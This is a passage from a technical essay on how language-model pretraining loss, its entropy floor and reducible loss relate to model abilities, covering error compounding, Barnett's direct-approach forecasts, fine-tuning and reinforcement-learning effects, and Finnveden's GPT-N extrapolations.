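The models' error rates rose as the task went on, whereas the formula assumes they stay constant. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced some of the earlier totals in the conversation with wrong ones. The more wrong totals the conversation contained, the more new errors the models made at turn 100. Very large models largely overcame the difficulty of long conversations, but earlier errors still affected them. Earlier errors did not affect Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before answering.

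Sinha and colleagues also measured how many steps leading models of 2025 could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 completed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. If errors were independent, the models would have got 99.990% and 99.948% of steps right, respectively. A difference of 0.04 percentage points would then account for a fivefold difference in the number of steps.

The study also mentions METR's finding that the length of software tasks leading models could complete half the time was doubling every seven months. By the formula, a model needs 50% accuracy per step to complete one-step tasks half the time, and 71%, 84%, 92% and 96% for tasks of two, four, eight and sixteen steps. Task length can therefore grow rapidly even as the gains in accuracy per step get smaller.

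These experiments support the claim that small differences in reliability matter over long tasks. They are weaker evidence about loss, which Sinha and colleagues didn't measure. GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet differ in both pretraining and post-training, and either could explain the gap. Real tasks also often allow a model to correct its mistakes, and a model that does this well can complete much longer tasks than the formula predicts, whatever its loss.

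### How long could a model pass for a human writer?

The direct approach, a forecasting method that Barnett proposed, turns reducible loss into a length of text. To derive that length, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, imagine a judge who reads a text one token at a time and must decide whether a human or a model wrote it. The judge knows the true probabilities $p$ of human writing and the model's probabilities $q$, and at first considers a human and a model equally likely to be the writer.

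By Bayes' rule, each token $x$ adds $\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$ to the logarithm of the odds that the writer is human. If the writer is human, the average addition per token is the divergence of $q$ from $p$, which is the reducible loss $R$. The judge stops on reaching 90% confidence either way, when the odds are 9 to 1 and their logarithm is 2.20 or −2.20. A judge who stops at 90% is right nine times in ten, so the average at the end is $0.9\times2.20 - 0.1\times2.20 = 1.76$. Dividing by the amount gained per token gives the average number of tokens the judge needs:

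$$k \approx \frac{1.76}{R}.$$

People are worse judges than this. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that people learn from each token more slowly by a constant factor, and they multiply $k$ by that factor. As the loss approaches its floor, $R$ goes to zero and $k$ grows without limit. The table gives the results for both Chinchilla fits, with a slowdown factor of 50 for the human judge.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Fit | Reducible loss (nats per token) | Tokens needed, ideal judge | Tokens needed, human judge |
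|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{24}$ | Original | 0.207 | 8.5 | 425 |
| $10^{24}$ | Refit | 0.143 | 12 | 620 |
| $10^{27}$ | Original | 0.071 | 25 | 1,240 |
| $10^{27}$ | Refit | 0.042 | 42 | 2,110 |

A thousandfold increase in compute lowers the total loss by only 5% to 7%, but roughly triples the amount of text the judge needs.

Barnett argued that passing for an expert requires an expert's competence. If so, the compute needed to fool a judge for the length of a scientific paper is an upper limit on the compute needed to automate science, since there may be easier routes than imitation. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* puts the average paper at about 5,600 tokens. With a slowdown of 50, reaching that length would take about $2\times10^{31}$ FLOP under the original fit and about 70 times less under the refit. Barnett's *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* gave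 a central estimate of $10^{30}$ to $10^{35}$ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and an upper bound of about $10^{40}$.

Epoch AI combined the method with projections of spending, hardware and algorithmic progress to predict when AI would bring about a change comparable to the industrial revolution. It assumed that the judge would need between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens, and that people were probably about 53 times slower than an ideal judge. The published model gives a 57% chance of such AI by 2030 and a median date of 2029. Epoch AI warned that these results came from extrapolating trends and were not its researchers' overall view.

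The date depends heavily on inputs that nobody has measured. *Now this is forecasting*, a 2024 guide to the method, reports a median of 2033 from the default settings of the interactive version. Requiring ten times more text moved it to 2057, and assuming people are only two to five times slower than an ideal judge moved it to 2076. In another version of the code, replacing the original Chinchilla fit with the refit moved the median from 2054 to 2044 and cut the median compute requirement from $10^{36}$ to $10^{34}$ FLOP. The refit has a higher floor, so the same models appear closer to human writing.

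*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* used estimates from a forecasting tournament called XPT as inputs to the Direct Approach model. With inputs from the tournament's superforecasters, who have strong records of accurate prediction, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070. But when asked directly, the superforecasters put the chance at 3.75%.

The calculation for an ideal judge is sound if the statistics of language are stable, which Barnett and Besiroglu assume for simplicity. *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) questions whether this is a good assumption for papers that report new discoveries. The forecast also requires the Chinchilla law, which was fitted on general text, to hold for scientific papers and at far greater compute.

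The constant slowdown is harder to defend. According to the review, a model's writing might be nearly indistinguishable from a person's except for an occasional obvious mistake. Suppose a model is perfect except that, at one token in a thousand, it has a 10% chance of writing something no human would. Its reducible loss is only 0.0001 nats per token. Under the formula, a human judge with a slowdown of 50 would need about 830,000 tokens to tell that the writer is not human. But the model makes such a mistake once every 10,000 tokens on average, and a judge who recognises one will know immediately.

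The example also shows a mismatch in the method, because log-loss measures how well the model predicts human text, while a judge reading the model's text needs to know how likely a human would be to write it. The two corresponding divergences can be very different. In the example, the divergence relevant to the judge is infinite, because the model sometimes writes text that has zero probability in human writing.

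Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to measure the slowdown and check whether it is constant. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure who had written it. Until someone runs this experiment on a range of models, the formula is more useful as evidence that small falls in loss can matter than as a way to forecast dates.

### Combining skills and learning rarer patterns

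Arora and Goyal have a theory of how ability could spread as the reducible loss shrinks. They assume that understanding a short piece of text takes $k$ skills at once, drawn at random from a very large set. For example, to understand the sentence about the councilmen who refused a permit, a reader has to work out what "they" refers to, follow the word "because", and know something about demonstrations. Multiple-choice questions test whether the model has understood each piece of text. The crucial assumption is that a model's average loss on these questions closely tracks its reducible loss on ordinary text.

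If a model makes mistakes on 10% of the pieces, and further training halves both its reducible loss and its mistake rate, it will make mistakes on 5%. When the pieces are joined at random into pairs, at most 10% of the joined texts will then contain a mistake. Each joined text involves $k$ random pairs of skills, just as each original piece involved $k$ random skills. The mathematical problem is the same as before, so the theory guarantees the same competence on pairs of skills after the extra training as it did on single skills before it. Halving the loss again extends the guarantee to groups of four skills.

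The number of possible skill combinations grows much faster than any training set could. With 10,000 skills, there are about 50 million pairs and 400 trillion groups of four. A model that is competent at a reasonable share of those groups must have learned to combine skills in ways it never saw in training. Halving the reducible loss takes roughly ten times more parameters and ten times more data, which together require a hundred times more compute. Starting from $10^{24}$ FLOP, halving the reducible loss lowers the total loss by only about 5%.

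These guarantees are minimums, so real gains could be larger. But they depend on the assumption about the questions, and Arora and Goyal prove only that suitable questions exist, and they describe those questions as fairly artificial. The theory also takes the scaling law as given, and it doesn't explain how a network learns to combine skills or predict how quickly the loss falls for each kind of text. If most of the improvement is on news articles, the average loss could fall while mathematical ability stays almost unchanged.

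Another explanation is that a small fall in loss may reflect the learning of many rare patterns. Language has a few very common patterns, such as basic grammar, and a huge number of rare ones, such as the conventions of a branch of chemistry. A model tends to learn the common patterns first because they affect the most tokens. Suppose that learning 1,000 patterns lowers the loss by 0.06 nats, and that learning the next 10,000, which are rarer, lowers it by another 0.04. Each rarer pattern lowers the loss by only a fifteenth as much on average, but the model learns ten times as many. If abilities depend on how many patterns a model knows, they can grow faster while the loss falls more slowly.

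Wang and colleagues' results fit part of this account. The times at which their models learned individual tokens followed a power law with a long tail, and this distribution largely determined the shape of the overall loss curve. When they gave more weight to texts whose tokens the model was due to learn in the next stretch of training, the validation loss fell 11% faster.

However, they counted tokens in a validation set, not distinct patterns, and their models learned fewer of those tokens as training went on. The measurements can't show whether the few tokens learned late represent many rare patterns, each appearing only once or twice in the validation set, or very little of any use.

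### The remaining loss may be mostly trivia

A small fall in loss can also bring almost no gain in ability. Much of the remaining reducible loss could come from names, dates, minor facts and the habits of particular writers. Suppose a model learns obscure facts, such as the name of a small town's mayor, that come up once every 500 tokens, and raises the probability of the right token from 0.01 to 0.9. Its average loss falls by 0.009 nats, four times as much as in the decisive-token example, but few benchmark scores would change.

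A model's loss can fall without any of its answers changing. Veličković and colleagues show that the loss on yes-or-no questions depends on both accuracy and confidence. A model that is right 80% of the time but always 99% confident has a loss of 0.93 nats. If it gives the same answers with 80% confidence, its loss drops to 0.50 nats. Better calibration is useful, but it wouldn't raise the model's score.

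A reader of Barnett's proposal raised a related worry about forecasts for science. Laboratories have probably already trained on most of the scientific papers they can get. If they now add text that has little to do with science, overall loss could keep falling while scientific ability stays the same. *LLMs on the Line* gives this worry some support. It found that, among models with the same architecture and tokenizer, the choice of training text substantially affected how loss on one kind of text related to loss on another. A fall in loss on web pages therefore doesn't imply a fixed improvement on anything else.

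The trivia argument is weakest when a task depends on specific facts. A fact that seems trivial in most contexts may be what a doctor or a programmer needs, and benchmarks such as MMLU test many such facts. The view that larger models mainly know more facts also does not easily explain the running-total task, because the larger models went much longer before failing even though the task required no outside knowledge.

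Removing most of the facts from the training text would be one way to test the argument. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained from scratch on text in which placeholders replace the names of people, places and events. A program makes the same replacements in each question and restores the names in the answer. If such a model reasoned as well as an ordinary model of the same size, reasoning at that level would not require knowledge of named things. Comparing the two models' losses on the words that were not replaced would help show how much of the reducible loss comes from trivia.

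Any estimate of the gains still to come also depends on the floor, and will be too high if the floor is set too low. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's loss on the August 2026 web text was 0.334 nats per byte. With a floor of 0.260, the bottom of the plausible range, and 4.3 bytes per token, its reducible loss would be 0.32 nats per token. Removing all of that loss would be equivalent to raising the probability of the correct token from 0.1 to 0.9 on about 145 tokens in every thousand. With the best-fitting floor of 0.317, the equivalent is only 33 tokens in every thousand.

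In the direct approach, setting the floor too low makes the model look less capable than it is. An ideal judge would need only about 6 tokens to identify DeepSeek-V4-Pro if the floor were 0.260, but 24 if it were 0.317. A floor that is too low therefore overstates how much the model can still improve and understates how closely it already matches human writing.

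## Can ability change while the loss stays the same?

A model at the entropy floor has no reducible loss, so any further gain in ability has to come from something other than lower loss. Nobody has brought a large model to the floor on natural text. Researchers have reached the floor with artificial languages, and they have also compared ordinary models whose losses are nearly equal.

### Models at the floor of an artificial language

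Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, generated text from rules they knew, so they could calculate its entropy exactly. One collection came from a random grammar, one from a hidden Markov model (a process that moves between unseen states and emits a token from each), and one from the language model OPT. They trained networks with 2 million to 730 million parameters to predict a hidden token from the words on both sides. The floors for this task were 3.196, 3.758 and 1.865 nats.

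They measured ability mostly with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to recover something about a sentence from a network's internal values, such as which grammatical category generated part of it. Among models with almost the same loss, the larger ones scored 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 percentage points higher on the three collections. Accuracy also kept rising when training continued after the loss had stopped falling.

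Liu and colleagues then tried to break the link on purpose. They trained one model with an extra objective designed to spoil its internal values for later tasks without raising its loss. They also considered a "lookup table", an imaginary model whose internal values are simply the true probabilities. These are the results for two tasks on the grammar text:

| Model | Loss (nats) | Task A | Task B |
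|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training meant to spoil later tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table is exactly at the floor and has the worst scores.

Two models at the floor give identical outputs in every context that occurs in the text, because zero divergence means that both give the true probabilities there. They can differ only in how they compute those outputs and in how they respond to contexts that never occur. The internal differences matter once someone trains the model further or attaches a classifier to it. The experiment is therefore evidence about how a base model could perform after such changes, and much weaker evidence about how it would score without them.

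### Flat and sharp solutions

Liu and colleagues attribute the differences to the flatness of the solution. The loss can be pictured as a landscape in which each position is a setting of all the model's parameters. Two settings can have equally low loss even if one lies on a broad valley floor and the other in a narrow ravine. Liu and colleagues measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature of the loss in every direction, so a higher trace means a sharper solution. On a third grammar task, the ordinary model had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the spoiled model had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%.

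Their theory also explains why training would find flat solutions. Each training step uses a small random batch of text. Because text is unpredictable, the batches keep pushing the parameters around even after the average loss has reached its minimum. Liu and colleagues prove that at the floor these random pushes are strongest in the directions where the loss curves most, so the model slowly drifts towards flatter solutions. A larger network can represent any function that a smaller one can and has more possible parameter settings, so its flattest solution is at least as flat.

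Flatness should matter for later training because it limits the damage that a change does. If fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specialised set of examples) moves the parameters by $\Delta$, the loss on the original text rises by approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} H\,\Delta,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian. Four times the curvature along the direction of the move means four times the damage.

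In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on real web text. They trained models of 20 million to 150 million parameters, some with a standard optimiser and some with one that favours flat regions of the loss surface. In one comparison, they fine-tuned 60-million-parameter models on program code until both kinds predicted the code equally well. The loss on web text rose by about 0.5 for the standard model and 0.1 for the flatter one. The flatter models still had an advantage when both kinds had equal loss on web text before fine-tuning.

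They also used the flat-seeking method for a short final phase of pretraining on OLMo-2-1B, an open model with a billion parameters. When fine-tuned on mathematics, this model lost 31% less of its general benchmark performance than a model with the usual final phase did.

So the explanation extends from artificial languages to a real model with a billion parameters, at least for forgetting. There is little evidence from larger models. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) describes an attempt to test one cause of sharpness in SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. The paper says the run was probably too short to track sharpness reliably, and a change of training data may have distorted it. Liu and colleagues say that reaching the floor on real large-scale text is too expensive for now.

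### When the model with the lower loss does worse

Changing the training recipe can lower a base model's loss but make the model perform worse after fine-tuning. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned each model on reasoning, language understanding and safety tasks.

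The clearest case is a billion-parameter model trained on 140 tokens per parameter. Its loss was 2.6088 nats with the usual weight decay of 0.1, 2.6208 with 0.3, and 2.7064 with 1.0. Both models with higher loss did noticeably better than the first on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. The largest gap in loss was 0.098 nats. On the original Chinchilla curve, a developer at that scale would need about three times more compute to lower the loss by that much.

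Across the whole study, models with lower loss still tended to do better after fine-tuning, though each group had at most ten. Han and colleagues warn that for very large or very heavily trained models, a much lower loss may outweigh the benefit of strong weight decay.

The learning rate has a similar effect. Developers usually shrink it towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the model's loss. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) kept it constant. The table compares the constant-rate models' results with the best result from any shrinking schedule on each measure.

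| Model size | Loss (nats) | Base model's average score | Average score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion parameters | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |

The reversal is consistent but small. A one-point difference in the average of three benchmarks would be easy to miss if the models also differed in size or data.

Longer pretraining can also make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints saved during the pretraining of OLMo-1B in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. The base model kept improving up to the last checkpoint, at 3 trillion tokens. After instruction tuning, however, that checkpoint scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint, and on several standard benchmarks it did no better than the 1.5-trillion-token one.

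To find out why, Springer and colleagues trained much smaller models from scratch and added random noise to their parameters. The same amount of noise raised the loss more in models that had trained for longer. At first the base model improves faster than its sensitivity grows, but eventually the added sensitivity outweighs further improvement.

This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, whose models improved with extra training. The results may differ because their models had already reached the floor, where, according to their theory, the drift towards flat regions takes over. OLMo-1B's loss was still falling, and its learning rate was shrinking too. Nobody knows which pattern a large model would follow as it neared the floor of natural text.

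Developers can partly avoid the harm from long pretraining. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that the harm shrinks when they move gradually from the pretraining text to the tuning examples, or keep mixing in some of the pretraining text. Springer and colleagues also did not see the harm in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for the smaller model.

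### How often scores follow the loss

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined how regularly scores change with loss across tasks. Gadre and colleagues had forecast their models' average error on 17 selected tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho looked at the same models on all 46 tasks with published results and found that only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the rest, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or were too noisy to extrapolate.

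Whether models with the same loss get the same benchmark scores can depend on the text used to measure the loss. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4 web text, models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama, another collection, followed the same curve relating loss to score on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark. When they measured it on program code, the C4 models had higher loss but better scores. This isn't very surprising, since HellaSwag doesn't test programming, but it means that "the same loss" only has meaning for a specified text.

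The details of the test also mattered. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one research group's results but followed a clean trend in another group's test, which used more answer choices. On the yes-or-no benchmark BoolQ, one group's models showed no trend because their losses covered too narrow a range.

The 39% is not the share of abilities that depend on loss, because a score that stays at chance and then jumps may depend entirely on loss and still fail the smoothness test. Many of the models were also too small for the harder tasks. The BoolQ result is a more relevant warning for models near the floor. As their total losses get closer together, differences in data and training recipe will account for more of the variation in scores, even if the reducible loss still matters.

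### Why tuning can raise scores and loss together

A base model predicts what people would write, including their mistakes. In post-training, developers train it to give answers that people prefer or that a program can verify.

Suppose that 40% of writers answer a certain question correctly and that three wrong answers get 20% each. A base model at the floor gives exactly these probabilities. Its loss on the answer is 1.33 nats, which nobody can reduce, and if it answers at random from its own probabilities it is right 40% of the time. Now suppose post-training moves the right answer to 97% and each wrong one to 1%. The model is right 97% of the time, but its loss on what people write rises to

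$$-0.4\ln 0.97 - 0.6\ln 0.01 = 2.78 \text{ nats}.$$

Both the score and the loss have more than doubled. The entropy floor therefore doesn't prevent a model from improving on such a question, even when its predictions of human text are perfect.

Real models show the same pattern. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 and OLMo base models with versions tuned by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. The tuned versions were better at tasks but consistently worse at predicting web pages, scientific papers and news, and worse even at predicting chat conversations. Further training on training text from the same collections did not close the gap.

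The tuned models had concentrated their probability on fewer continuations. When they continued their own output, the most likely next token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. A tuned model's loss on ordinary text is therefore a poor guide to its ability, and forecasters who use loss should take it from the base model.

### More computation for each answer

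A model can also score higher with no change to its parameters, and so with no change to its loss on any fixed text. The simplest method is to let it try several times. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p = 0.05$, at least one of 16 attempts succeeds 56% of the time. Someone or something still has to pick out the right attempt. A test suite can do this for a program. A vote among the attempts can do it for a question with a short answer, but only if the right answer is the most common.

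Writing out the steps can also improve a model's answers without changing its loss. If a model asked for 17 × 24 first writes 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, it then only has to add them. These intermediate results add no information to the question, but a network does a limited amount of computation for each token, and writing the steps spreads the work over many tokens.

Average loss is an awkward guide to what repeated attempts can achieve. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, argue that the relevant quantity is coverage, meaning whether the model gives good answers enough probability to turn up within $N$ attempts. They measure the failures of coverage. Let $\pi$ be the true probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and $\hat\pi$ the model's. Then

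$$\text{Cov}_N = \Pr\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

is the share of real responses that the model makes at least $N$ times too unlikely. The reducible loss is the average of the logarithm of the same ratio. A few terrible cases can dominate that average. Suppose one response in a thousand is of a kind that a model considers impossible. Its average loss is infinite, yet its coverage fails for only 0.1% of responses.

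Chen and colleagues prove that low loss guarantees some coverage:

$$\text{Cov}_N \le \frac{D}{\ln N - 1},$$

where $D$ is the divergence added up over the whole response. For long responses this guarantee is very weak. At $10^{27}$ FLOP, the original Chinchilla fit leaves 0.071 nats of reducible loss per token, or 71 nats over 1,000 tokens. The bound then says nothing at all until $N$ reaches about $2\times10^{31}$ attempts. Fortunately, they also prove that ordinary pretraining can improve coverage much faster than the loss suggests. In their experiments on a graph puzzle, the divergence kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse, and coverage was the better predictor of success with many attempts.

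### Does the base model's loss predict the result of reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers produced many of the recent gains in mathematics and programming. The model attempts each problem many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If the final score depended only on this stage, a flattening pretraining loss would hardly matter.

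Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied the connection with chess, where a program can check every move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, showed them examples of written-out analysis, and then trained them by reinforcement learning on puzzles. They summarised 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning with the formula

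$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $R$ is the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt, $L$ the pretraining loss, $N$ the number of parameters, $T$ the number of pretraining tokens and $C_{\text{RL}}$ the compute spent on reinforcement learning. $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference amount.

The first term sets the level of the score, which was higher when loss was lower. Loss predicted scores better after more reinforcement learning, with the rank correlation, ignoring its sign, rising from 0.93 after a little to 0.99 after a lot. The second term sets how fast the score improves, and models that had seen more games improved faster. A billion-parameter language model trained on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical text, showed the same pattern.

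The experiments varied different things, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with the weight-decay study. Shen and colleagues lowered the loss by adding parameters and data under one basic recipe, while Han and colleagues changed the recipe and held size and data fixed. Loss seems to predict the final score well when it falls because of scale, but less reliably when it falls because of a training setting. Another possible explanation is that supervised fine-tuning, which Han and colleagues used, disturbs a model more than reinforcement learning does. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning on mathematics lowered a model's scores on general benchmarks by 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning barely lowered them.

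### Do the gains have limits of their own?

Reinforcement learning might only make a model more consistent at what it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their tuned versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The tuned versions solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its tuned version when both had 128 attempts.

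Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved. At least one solution used sound reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems, so lucky guesses do not explain the base model's success. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what current methods can achieve, although a model can still learn new reasoning from a stronger model's solutions.

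Later studies suggest that limit is less strict. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* reports that applying reinforcement learning directly to an unfinished base model improved its results both with one attempt and with 32. In the chess experiments, results with 16 attempts barely changed for the larger models. But on hard puzzles, training sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% to one of the model's three most likely moves. In other cases, it made the model more likely to choose a wrong move it already favoured.

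Both accounts can be true. A move with a probability of 3% will turn up at least once in 64 attempts 86% of the time, so Yue and colleagues would count it as something the model could already do. But a user who gets only one answer still gains a lot when training makes the move much more likely. The base model's coverage determines how low the starting probability can be before training never finds the right answer, and that limit is what matters for the floor.

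Reinforcement learning also has diminishing returns. In a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, described the share of mathematics problems solved after compute $C$ by an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

The score starts at $R_0$ and approaches a ceiling $A$, reaching half of that gain at $C_{\text{mid}}$. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the scores over the next 50,000.

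The ceiling depended on the training recipe as well as the base model. For a model with 8 billion parameters, using more precise arithmetic in just the last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. A larger model had a higher ceiling. As with the plateaus in pretraining, a flat curve may only mean that the recipe could be improved.

These ceilings are about as hard to measure as the entropy floor. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the plateau usually appears only after more compute than most training runs use. Before that, a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits about as well as a curve that levels off. The paper's forecasts for mathematics were reliable up to twice the compute, but those for programming and planning varied more.

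### How much of recent progress comes from lower loss?

The best evidence on this comes from *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed thousands of open models released between 2022 and 2026. It estimated how high the best post-trained models score for a given amount of pretraining compute, using the 98th percentile so that a few odd results would not set the limit.

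The answer depends on the benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, base models were already close to that limit, so most of the ability came from pretraining. They were far below it on hard competition mathematics and on following instructions. The limit for mathematics also rose over time at the same pretraining compute, while on four of the six benchmarks it barely changed.

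Part of the rise in mathematics performance comes from pretraining rather than post-training. Developers have been adding better mathematical text to the pretraining data, which lowers the loss on mathematics without using more compute, so models trained with equal compute can have different losses. The survey cannot separate this effect from the effects of better tuning or longer reasoning at answer time.

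Even perfect data would not give a single percentage, because the stages depend on each other. Take a made-up benchmark with these scores:

| | Without post-training | With post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Old base model | 20% | 45% |
| New base model | 30% | 70% |

The total gain from 20% to 70% is 50 points. Improving the base model before post-training adds 10 points, so pretraining accounts for a fifth of the gain. If post-training comes first, improving the base model adds 25 points, and pretraining accounts for half. The chess results suggest that pretraining and post-training interact this way in real models, since better-pretrained models gained more from each increase in reinforcement learning.

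Post-training compute has also been growing from a small base. Khatri and colleagues note that the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used only 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining, and that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3. Such increases get much harder to repeat once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the compute budget.

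Lower pretraining loss therefore probably accounts for most of the recent progress on tests of knowledge. In mathematics, programming and instruction following, a large part of the gains came from post-training and longer reasoning, which could have raised scores considerably even if the loss had stayed the same. But progress would probably have been slower, because both methods work better with a better base model.

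## How have forecasts built on the loss trend fared?

Lower loss explains only part of recent progress, so forecasts built on it could easily have gone wrong. Their accuracy is also indirect evidence about the floor, because a forecaster who ignores a real floor will eventually predict losses that no model can reach.

### Finnveden's forecast from GPT-3

In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Finnveden sorted GPT-3's benchmarks into 11 categories, such as translation, arithmetic and reading comprehension, and plotted each category's average score against the logarithm of the loss. Finnveden then extended the scores along straight lines and along S-curves that are steepest at 50%. Finnveden expected the lines to be too optimistic above 90%, and thought the S-curves were more likely to be too pessimistic than too optimistic.

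Finnveden used a scaling law from Kaplan and colleagues, which has no floor, to calculate the compute needed to reach each loss. In that law, $L \propto N^{-0.076}$, where $L$ is the loss and $N$ is the model's size. A bigger model also needs more text, so compute $C$ grows as $N^{1.74}$, which gives $L \propto C^{-0.044}$.

Finnveden judged that near-best scores would take at least 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, at a cost of about \$1 billion in 2020 prices. Finnveden would have been somewhat surprised if a hundredfold increase were enough, but thought a second hundredfold increase might be. Success became more likely than not, in Finnveden's view, only with 100,000 to 1 million times GPT-3's compute, costing \$100 billion to \$1 trillion. GPT-3 used about $3\times10^{23}$ FLOP, so a 1,000-fold increase is roughly $3\times10^{26}$ FLOP, and an increase of 100,000 to 1 million times is roughly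 $3\times10^{28}$ to $3\times10^{29}$ FLOP.

Models will probably never reach the losses that the forecast implies for these milestones. Starting from GPT-3's 1.73 nats per token, the law gives at most about 1.3 nats after three orders of magnitude and about 1.0 after five and a half. These losses are roughly 0.43 and 0.34 bits per character, well below both Chinchilla floors (0.57 and 0.61).

The forecast of scores could still be right, because Finnveden was in effect extrapolating the trend in scores against compute and expected it to continue even if the loss flattened.

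### Adding PaLM and GPT-4

In 2022 Google published results for PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters trained on 780 billion tokens. Finnveden added the results to the old graph in *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”*. PaLM used about eight times as much compute as GPT-3. The graph's horizontal axis shows loss, which Finnveden had to predict for PaLM from the Kaplan laws.

Hoffmann and colleagues had just shown that following the Kaplan scaling laws meant training on too little data. A reader commenting on *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* overlaid charts from their Chinchilla paper and estimated by eye that performance requiring $10^{27}$ FLOP under the Kaplan laws would require about $10^{25}$ under the new ones. If that is right, Finnveden's compute estimates were too high by up to a factor of 100, for reasons unrelated to the entropy floor.

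In 2023, Finnveden redrew the graph with the Chinchilla reducible loss on the horizontal axis, so the forecast included a floor for the first time. The table lists the values the published Chinchilla formula gives for some of the models. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or data, so the GPT-4 entry assumes, as Finnveden did, a compute-optimal model trained with $2\times10^{25}$ FLOP, which is Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute.

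| Model | Total loss (nats per token) | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 family, 1.3 billion parameters | 2.26 | 0.57 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 2.00 | 0.31 |
| PaLM | 1.92 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4 | 1.83 | 0.14 |

Finnveden adjusted the GPT-3 values somewhat because the smaller models had probably not made full use of their data. PaLM, by contrast, was trained on too little text for its size. According to the formula, a compute-optimal model could match PaLM's loss with little more than a quarter of the compute PaLM used.

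OpenAI reported GPT-4's scores on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks in the original graph. GPT-4 did better than the trend on ARC, a set of school science questions, and matched it on HellaSwag. It did worse than the trend on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can identify what a pronoun refers to, and on DROP, which combines reading with arithmetic. Its average across the four was on trend.

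This is some evidence that scores follow the reducible loss. On a logarithmic axis of reducible loss, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is 1.3 times as long as the step from the 1.3-billion-parameter model to GPT-3, but on an axis of total loss it is only 0.7 times as long. A forecaster using total loss would have expected a little over half as much progress as one using reducible loss, at least on a scale such as the logit, where S-curves become straight lines.

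The evidence is weak, though. An average of four benchmarks is noisy, and Finnveden described these four as almost saturated, which leaves little room for forecasts to differ. GPT-4 also benefited from better algorithms and fine-tuning. Finnveden had expected these to lift it above a trend based on compute, so he thought it might really be slightly below trend.

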